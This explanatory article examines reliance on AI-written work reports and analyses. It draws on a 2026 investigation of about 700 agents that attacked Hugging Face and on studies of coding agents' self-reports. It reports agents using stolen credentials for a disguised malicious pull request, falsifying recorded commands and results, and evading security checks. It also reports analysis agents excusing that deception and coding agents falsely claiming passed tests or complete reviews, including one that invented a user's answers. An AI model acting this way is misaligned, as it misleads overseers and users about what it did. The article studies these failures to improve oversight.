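# Dependence on AI-written summaries and explanations of AI work

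## What people read when AI does the work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by operating other software. If someone asks about a crashing program, a chatbot replies with advice, while an agent can open the program's files, run it, read the error message, change the code and run it again. Companies now use agents to write software, run experiments and analyse the results. The people who assign this work seldom watch it happen. They read about it afterwards, usually in text that a model also wrote, such as a closing message, a description of the code change or sometimes a digest of several such messages. People depend on AI-written summaries when they use them to decide whether to accept the work, correct it or build on it, without looking at the work itself.

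### The records an agent leaves

An agent works in a loop. When a developer asks why a login page loads slowly, for example, the model generates a short piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command that searches a folder. The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold or harness, runs the command and returns the result, and the model generates its next step based on everything so far. After dozens or hundreds of rounds, the model generates a message with no tool request in it, which ends the loop and goes to the developer.

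The scaffold keeps a list of all these rounds, separate from the closing message. Most software projects also use a version control system, most commonly Git, which stores every past state of the code and creates further records.

| Record | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, or log | The files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the results that came back | The scaffold writes it automatically |
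| Diff | The lines of code that a change added and removed | Version-control software computes it by comparing two versions |
| Commit message | A short note on one saved change | The model |
| Pull-request description | The text that goes with a pull request, which is a proposed code change for others to review | The model |
| Changelog | A list, for users, of what differs between one release and the next | The model, or a person |
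| Work report | The agent's message to its user about what it did and what came of it | The model |

A model writes a commit message or work report the way it writes everything else, one token at a time, and no step in the basic loop checks the sentence "all tests pass" against the earlier test output. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) call the agent's stated plan and closing report a "narrative layer", distinct from the log, which the agent does not write. They argue that older research on trust in machines assumed a display designed by an engineer, whereas an agent writes the account of its own behaviour.

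*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's report was less accurate than a diff would have been. A user's program kept failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist before any other part of the program asked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code was discarding every database instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the change it reported, but its claim about what the change achieved was false.

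Traces and diffs contain some model prose too. Diffs include the explanatory comments in code, and Yang and colleagues mention an experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which a participant relied on a comment describing behaviour that the code did not have. An agent can also give part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent, which reports back. In common designs, the first agent's trace includes only the closing message from the subagent's work, so one agent's work report appears among another agent's "results". The trace may also contain the model's reasoning only in condensed form. Of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, 670 contained any reasoning text, with a median length of 40 characters, which looks like a summary of the reasoning.

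### How much there is to read

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. A follow-up posted on November 18, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled *The jagged frontier*, extended the count to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the follow-up's figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of running time. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. In June, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, the heaviest one per cent of the company's daily users had more than 60 hours of agent running time a day. The two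 groups are not quite the same, but the average researcher's use in October was apparently not far below what had been extreme use four months earlier.

The spending is as uneven as the hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports from the same post that, at list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

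Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code engineers were merging into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without considering their quality. The number of lines is still a roughly accurate measure of how much someone might have to read.

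The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index behind this figure relies partly on ratings that Claude generated, so readers of the figure are also depending in part on an AI's description of AI work.

Nobody can read everything AI agents write as they work. In an example from Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. The answer is two city names, but reading the log at 240 words a minute takes half an hour. A developer with ten such logs a day would need five hours to read them, compared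 with about six minutes for ten work reports of 150 words each.

Real coding sessions are longer. The sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection average about 460 transcript entries, and those in which the agent used any tools average 65 tool calls. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors under a single engineer, who estimated that a person would have needed four years for the job. Reading each fix for 15 minutes would have taken that engineer five working weeks. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck of AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A developer who had to read every trace in full would lose much of the time the agent had freed, so the time saved by reading less is most of the reason delegating to agents is worthwhile.

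Agents read these texts as well. When a task outlasts one session, a new agent usually starts without the old one's full trace and works from a written summary, which developers call a handoff. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of agents as one of three things Anthropic measures about its own development work. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Anthropic measures this because people hand work to agents, and those agents hand dozens of separate tasks to subagents. A person at the top of such a chain reads a report that a model wrote from other reports.

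### How developers oversee agents

The research on how developers oversee AI work is thin but fairly consistent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich collect the main studies. In one, interviews with seventeen developers found that they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. In another, four software engineers observed working with an assistant paid less attention as the task went on and overlooked details of its output. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three user studies and found that people had trouble verifying an agent's work from a basic trace. An interface designed to help participants find errors improved their accuracy, but it raised their confidence more. Yang and colleagues also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers oversaw agents after the fact, through outputs, stated reasons and summaries of changes.

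The samples of seventeen and four people are small, and people don't always do what they tell an interviewer they do, but usage data are consistent with the interviews. According to an excerpt reposted by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, an Anthropic study of its coding agent Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so this doesn't look like plain carelessness. They seem to stop approving every step and instead interrupt when something looks wrong, which works as long as the problem shows up somewhere they are looking.

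Anthropic used a classifier to sort the decisions in coding sessions into planning (the goal, the general approach and when the job is finished) and execution (the choice of files, code and commands). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions. A developer therefore knows quite well what they asked for, but the agent made most of the choices about how to do it. The developer may first learn of those choices from the work report, if the agent included them.

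A spot check of the output can miss a bad choice of method. The computational biology lab where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, including comparing how fast fruit flies move with a small light on and with it off. The proper procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the group's mean, so the final numbers fell within the tolerance and the benchmark marked the run correct. After the team went back over the steps, the lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

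### How a summary can fail

People who study summaries have a few terms for the ways a summary can go wrong, and an invented example makes them easier to tell apart. Say that an agent tests whether new training data improve a small language model, using a test of 2,000 questions. Most of the experiment's 200-line log is routine, such as files loading and the agent restarting run 4 after it runs out of memory. Averaged over five runs, the model answers 71% of the questions correctly with the old data and 75% with the new data. But line 143 shows that an automatic check found 300 of the test questions in the new training data, and the agent does nothing about it.

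That line means the leaked questions alone could account for the entire improvement. The four-point gain is 80 questions. At its usual rate, the old model would get about 213 of the 300 leaked questions right, so a model that had memorised all 300 would get about 87 more.

Now the agent writes its report. One version might go like this:

> With the new training data, test accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, averaged over five runs.

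Every statement in that summary is true. The summary is also faithful, meaning that its source, the log, supports every statement. It is still a bad summary because it has an omission, meaning that it leaves out something important from the source. It also leaves out the memory failure in run 4, but that isn't an omission because the failure has no bearing on whether to use the new data. Whether missing information counts as an omission depends on what the reader has to decide, so omissions are harder to define and count than false statements.

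A different version might run:

> With the new training data, test accuracy rose from 71% to 75%. Some test questions also appeared in the training data, but a rerun without them gave the same result.

This one mentions the leak but dismisses it by citing a rerun that never took place. The claim about the rerun is unsupported, meaning that the source contradicts it or does not establish it. It is also an overclaim, a report of work that the trace shows the agent did not do. Yang and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they examined.

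Or the agent might write this:

> With the new training data, test accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, averaged over five runs. Run 4 ran out of memory and a restart fixed it. Training took six and a half hours in total. Charts are in the results folder. Some training and test questions overlap.

The log again supports every statement, and this version mentions the leak. But the leak comes last, after the charts, and is described as "some overlap" rather than 300 questions out of 2,000. This is a salience error, which means the summary includes the important point but gives it too little weight, or gives a minor point too much. A check for faithfulness alone would pass both this version and the one-sentence version, and would catch only the one that reports a rerun that never happened.

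How much harm any of these does depends on the reader, and psychologists have named two habits that make it worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid offers, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking. Omission neglect is the tendency to overlook missing information and judge as if the information given were complete. A suspicious reader of the version with the rerun could search the log and find that no rerun took place, but the one-sentence version gives the same reader nothing to search for.

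## The 2026 investigation in which AI agents analysed other agents' records

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after finding an unintended way to exchange messages. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to establish what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they reached their findings mostly by reading what other AI agents had written.

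### The material and the method

OpenAI gave the researchers two main sets of records. The first contained over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The second contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run and its full reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts contain roughly as much text as 10,000 novels.

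A transcript of just one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. If all three researchers had read twelve hours a day on all six days, they would have finished about four transcripts of that length.

Instead, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to run what they called analysis agents, many of which managed large trees of subagents. OpenAI provided the model use for free, and the researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or some $300 per transcript. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in under four minutes.

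Much of the work consisted of what Wijk and colleagues call sweeps, each a search of every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. They ran twelve on the full set. In a sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts section by section and listed the entries that seemed to fit, explaining each one and rating how important or interesting it was from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, sometimes sent subagents to examine whole transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy anecdotes. The researchers worked from these write-ups and looked up selected passages. They also read many of the messages themselves, and some randomly chosen parts of transcripts. A statement in their report may therefore have gone through two or three rounds of summary, each of which can lose information, before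 a person saw it.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, about 28 hours of reading at 400 words a page. The researchers did not read all of it, and for three of the twelve sweeps they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis. The pages were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings, a salience error on a large scale. Spot checks were also difficult, because a single message or snippet of reasoning meant little without a lot of context. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that he had half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation" ("slop" is slang for careless AI output).

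### Transcripts that were missing

On the first visit, at the end of July, the researchers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI added about 200 more while they worked. On the second visit, a week later, they checked how much of the incident these transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified the writers of three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and identified six, so the first search had missed half of the writers that could be found. After taking a larger sample, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

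Everything the analysis agents had written up to then left out about two thirds of the incident. They could have summarised those transcripts faithfully and still given the researchers a wrong idea of what happened. The researchers could measure how much was missing only because they could compare the transcripts with a second record, the messages.

OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of records for the third visit, in mid-August. This time an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains that the published report's account came together only on that visit. Until then, for example, the researchers had thought that the word PHASEONE in the agents' messages and reasoning referred to a stage in one of their projects. It was an agent's name, and it usually referred to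 an agent that had coordinated a large part of the others' work. Greenblatt adds that they reached a decent understanding of many of the central points only on the final day.

### Errors in the analysis

Wijk and colleagues expect their report to contain undetected errors by the analysis agents, because they caught several of the known errors late. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early draft of a figure, and the researchers did not realise this for some time. Another agent made up a number of differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them.

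The investigation had many smaller failures. The researchers asked one agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some real examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked. Near the end of the last visit, the researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort messages by topic. It could not reliably separate two of the main categories, so the researchers merged them. They had no chance to inspect the context it had received for each message.

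The researchers added one anecdote to the report after they had left OpenAI's offices, where the transcripts were. It was about an agent that had been asked to run an experiment that could ruin its own task. The researchers say in a footnote that the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear whether it had confirmed that the experiment took place, and that they no longer had the transcript to check.

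In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, the agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded commands or results. The cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot once someone looked, but an early search for deception had missed them. A later search for tampering found the 96 but still missed some cases that the researchers knew of from elsewhere.

The researchers could check their estimates of when actions took place against known times, a kind of test that is impossible for a claim such as "the agents rarely tried to deceive people". The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the researchers and their analysis agents estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see the time. To test the method, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Across about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12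 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and the tests provide little evidence about accuracy in stretches with few known times. OpenAI also looked up 20 exact times, which agreed with the estimates to within a few minutes.

### Charitable readings

According to Wijk and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They describe many episodes that they knew only from an analysis agent's account, and they worry that these accounts make the analysed agents look better intentioned than they were. The accounts might also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated those agents were.

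One case clearly shows the charitable slant. An agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository as a draft pull request, describing it as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, and the researchers considered the account substantially misleading as a result.

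The researchers then had a second analysis agent review the behaviour. It replied that the first one may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because the attacking agent had obtained approval from "the board" and, as far as that agent knew, may also have had the repository owner's approval. The board was the message board the attacking agents were using to talk to one another. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

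The first account was too mild, so a good review would have made it harsher. Someone who read only the two analyses would have ended up further from the truth, and probably more confident, than someone who read only the first. The analysis agents ran on the same model, so the second was likely to share the first's mistakes and therefore miss them. Wijk and colleagues did not see either agent plainly lie, and have no specific evidence that either played down the deception on purpose.

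Other cases are harder to judge. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned picking a method that would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this was not very concerning, because the first agent was dealing with a web service that rejects malicious-looking content and no person was involved. This argument may well be right. The researchers give it in a footnote and attribute it to the analysis agent.

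This matters most for one of the report's main findings, that the agents reasoned about evading automated security checks all the time but very seldom about evading people. That finding comes largely from an analysis agent's overall document on the deception sweep, where an AI analyst that read the records too charitably would distort the results most. The researchers are careful to write that an analysis agent "stated" it and that the sweeps cannot rule out stronger examples. The finding has a little outside support, because OpenAI staff told the researchers that the company's own monitoring for severe deception had so far found nothing notable. But the short summary that Greenblatt (2026) posted under the same title states that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". It mentions a sweep but not that an AI model did the sweeping and wrote up the results.

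### If the analyst had been deceptive

The researchers had no protection against an analysis agent that lied to them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and its agents made up about 5% of those in the attack. Reading the transcripts might even have made it more likely to think of cooperating with other agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies but are not confident they would have detected one. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the method was "completely not robust" to a model trying to hide the most concerning material from the researchers, although she does not think this happened.

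Commenters on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, questioned the choice of model. One thought it might be tolerable for now but would be unacceptable if models really were scheming together. Others asked whether the researchers could have used Claude, or a model whose internal workings outsiders can examine. The question seems fair, since a model from another company would at least not have taken part in the attack.

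*How good are slop-vestigators?* presents a later benchmark built from another incident, in which OpenAI agents had used a public wiki as a message board. The researchers gave the wiki's logs to twelve models, and each had to work out what had happened and write a report. The OpenAI models were less likely than the others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. To test whether they were favouring their own company, the researchers made a second version of the logs with Anthropic's names in place of OpenAI's. The OpenAI models were just as reluctant on average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on these findings when the culprit appeared to be Anthropic (24% against 15%), but the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own company and put the chance of a cover-up at about 5%. Whatever the cause, some weaker models from other companies did suggest that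 the agents came from an AI company, so an investigator who used only OpenAI's models would have been more likely to miss that possibility.

### Whether people would have done better

Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Hugging Face also used AI to investigate its side of the attack, running analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*.

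The researchers also believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports, with a better sense of how certain each finding was. Better prompts helped somewhat, but the researchers are still less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Their comparison with a person is a judgement from experience, since no team of people has done the same job. "Enough time" is also a large condition, because by the reckoning above one person reading full time would need more than thirty years for the whole set. But METR had already reached the same view in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which the researchers link to for the finding that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Greenblatt had made a related complaint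 in April in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, where he describes AI systems that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Working out why a thousand agents did something is a task with all three features.

The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much such an analyst leaves out. Its creators took 38 findings from the human investigators' report and scored each model mainly on how many of them its own report covered. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 51.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 48.6%, so METR and Redwood had not picked a poor analyst by the standards of the day. The scores come with some caveats:

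- The models worked alone for at most two hours and could not start subagents, while the researchers at OpenAI spent days directing theirs.
- The models received a fixed set of logs, so they never had to notice that most of the evidence was missing.
- A model got no credit for a true finding that the people had missed.
- Another model did the grading, and the creators had seen its scores when they checked it against their own.

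GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored only 38.4%. When the creators asked for 5,000-word reports instead of 3,000-word ones, Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points, the largest gain among the models they tried this on. Astra had evidently found some of the important facts the first time but left them out in favour of others.

Greenblatt thinks that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than better models are making them easier to investigate. The benchmark results are mixed evidence for this. Stronger models generally did better, and Sol's score rose from 29% with ten minutes to 48.6% with two hours, but Astra's result shows that a newer model can be worse at judging what to report. Greenblatt also says that future investigations may be harder, because in this one the agents reasoned and wrote to each other in ordinary language, they weren't much more capable than people,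 and there was no strong reason to suspect the analysis agents of sabotage.

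## What coding agents report about their own work

A coding agent usually describes its own work, whereas the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation described what other agents had done. Researchers can check a coding agent's description against the trace, and several teams did so in 2026. They often used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to let a logging tool record their coding agents while they worked on their own projects.

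### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared traces with closing reports across SWE-chat, which holds 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They used a language model to split each report into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the trace. Their measure of omission is the share of actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim matches ÷ all actions in the trace)

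Suppose an agent fixes a slow login page in 20 actions. It opens eleven files, edits three, runs the tests once and uses five other commands to look around. It then reports that it rewrote the session check, added a cache and ran the tests. Those three claims match three actions, so omission is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85.

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a trace and a usable report, the reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

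Much of this omission is normal for a summary. The developer with the slow login page doesn't need a list of the eleven files the agent opened, and a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the trace. The formula also limits how low omission can go, because each claim can match only one action. Four claims about 59 actions can't bring omission below 0.93, and an agent that truthfully reported updating the copyright notice in 39 files would get credit for only one of them.

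The formula also doesn't weight facts by importance. In the invented experiment with the leaked test questions, a report that mentioned the leak would score no better than one that mentioned the location of the charts instead.

The one-in-eleven figure therefore measures how much a reader depends on the agent's choice of what to mention, and it is weak evidence about whether the agent chose well. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, which is far too small to serve as a warning. A count limited to actions with serious consequences would be more informative. The traces include 1,148 commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and leaving one of those out of a report would often be a fault.

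Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the trace a reader could reconstruct. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the text implied, sorted into six kinds such as reading files, writing files and running commands. They scored the list with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the list is mostly right and covers most of the trace. For example, the model might list two edits and one command from the login report. All three are right but cover only 15% of the actions, so the F1 is 0.26. The average F1 over 5,289 sessions was 0.20.

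The researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. An experienced developer would probably score higher because they know that agents open files before editing them.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, and in this collection they abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined whether the closing report followed the plan or the actual work. They converted each plan, trace and report into a sequence of actions, each labeled as one of six kinds. For each report, they calculated the fraction of its sequence that also appears in the same order in the plan, then subtracted the corresponding fraction for the trace.

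Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run the tests. It reads and writes but never runs anything, then reports all three steps. The whole reported sequence appears in the plan and two thirds of it appears in the trace, so the result is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

Across 2,327 sessions the median was exactly zero, so reports in general did not lean toward the plan. But the number rose as the work departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). Where the work had departed most, the reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the trace. A developer who had approved the plan would probably take such a report as confirmation that the agent had followed it.

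Some of that trend follows from how the result is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, its trace contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the trace, and the result cannot be positive whatever the agent writes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that the lengths of the three sequences do not explain the trend, but their check doesn't remove the overlap between the two measures. The drift is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlation suggests.

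One coding agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the project's shared copy, but its trace contains no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to estimate how common such claims are by having a language model judge them. When they checked 99 of the judgements by hand, they disagreed with 44, mostly because the model had accepted claims that they rejected. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's count.

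### What the false claims are like

Yang and colleagues did this checking by hand. They first collected cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, placing a few in more than one.

Overstated task success is the largest category, with 69% of the claims. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see them all. The page was still requesting 100 at a time, so the new default had no effect. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user cared about had not changed.

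Misreported observations make up 13%. One agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had added 4 and the total was 10. In another session, an agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to the lines beginning "Checked", which showed only that the check had run.

Faulty technical explanations account for 12%. In one case, an agent traced a silent audio player to one browser function and stated as fact that the function produced no sound, without a test to rule out other possible causes.

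In the remaining 8%, the agent had real evidence but applied it to the wrong thing. One agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, based on a real health check of the previous version. The new version had not yet started.

Most of these agents had done real work but overstated what it achieved. The overstatements are hard to catch with a spot check, because a reviewer will find a real edit and passing tests. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents should state what they checked and what they did not. One agent in their collection tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung at once. The agent could have reported that the plugin loaded with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

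Since every case began with a complaint, the four percentages describe the errors that users notice and agents admit. Yang and colleagues also drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took at most one report from each. They found unfaithful claims in 162 of the 435 usable reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more. One researcher compared each report with the trace and another verified the result. They did not mark a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it. They also did not count claims that the records could not settle, so the true share could be higher.

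After a user challenged a claim, settling the matter took an average of 4.29 user messages and 12.71 minutes. A few long cases raised the averages, and the medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes. The times include the agent's responses, tool runs and waits, but not the user's reading and typing, so the amount of human effort is unknown. Some of the time also went into finishing the job. For example, the agent that had pushed to the wrong repository had to find the right one and push again.

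Users were unhappy in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. The false report is probably only part of the reason, since broken software annoys people even when an agent describes it honestly.

### Reviews that skipped files

Real sessions vary too much to compare models fairly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the same five tasks, a test they call OverclaimBench. They checked only the agents' claims about whether they had looked at everything they were supposed to review.

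Three of the tasks are code reviews of 100 to 221 files each: a security audit of a billing service, a check of a company's cloud set-up, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. The researchers planted 15 defects across the five tasks, including a fraud alarm that triggered nothing and a backup job that reported success while failing. Each model can process all the files for a task at once, so an agent had room to read everything.

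Each model did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the code reviews. This made 1,140 runs in total. The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. They then had a language model compare the agent's final reply and any saved report with the list of touched files, and classify what the agent had told the user.

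| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
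| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues classify 80.4% of these incomplete reviews as misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). Counting silence as misleading is reasonable, even though every summary leaves things out, because the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

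Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The better models in a family were no more honest about the gaps they left.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. The misses come mostly from not reading, rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose lines they had read in full and 2% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. But in those cases the user knew that the review was incomplete.

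Even among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. An agent can also miss a defect in text it has read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a flawed step and asked it to sign off on the proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the flawed step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step came with a justification, though the flawed step had none.

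These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so a user who asks for a review of five files should expect far fewer false claims. The researchers developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Requiring and forbidding subagents

Dividing the files among several agents is an obvious remedy for incomplete reading. Smyth and colleagues tested it on the three Claude and three GPT models in the table. They ran each task 20 times with an instruction to use subagents for substantial parts of the work and 20 times with an instruction not to use any, for a total of 1,200 runs.

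| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Agents that used subagents produced much better reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, they were less likely to report that it was. Smyth and colleagues stress the second result and conclude that delegation does not improve honesty.

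Delegating to subagents helped users, who don't know whether a review they receive is complete. Based on the percentages, misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183 out of 600, and reviews that admitted a gap fell from about 66 to 12. Among reviews that admitted no gap, the share that were misleading fell from roughly half to a little under a third. But with subagents, the agent admitted gaps so seldom that a user who relied on it to flag an incomplete review would rarely have been warned.

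The first agent may receive only a subagent's closing message. If that message falsely claims that the subagent read everything, the first agent can repeat the claim without having seen any evidence against it. The experiment did not distinguish these cases from ones in which the first agent had the evidence and ignored it.

### Why the rates differ so much

Other researchers have published figures that look hard to reconcile with these. One team had a language model judge 8,600 coding sessions, mostly from SWE-chat, and found severe overselling of results in only 1.8%. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented all sixteen answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user replied that they were confused about where the answers had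 come from.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) used a model to search 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 disputes found, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting the state of its own work.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents handling simulated customer-service requests, where a database records whether a refund or booking change happened. In 35.6% of 1,730 failed attempts, the agent told the customer that the job was done. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and found that the records contradicted 9 of 61 closing reports.

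| Source | What counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
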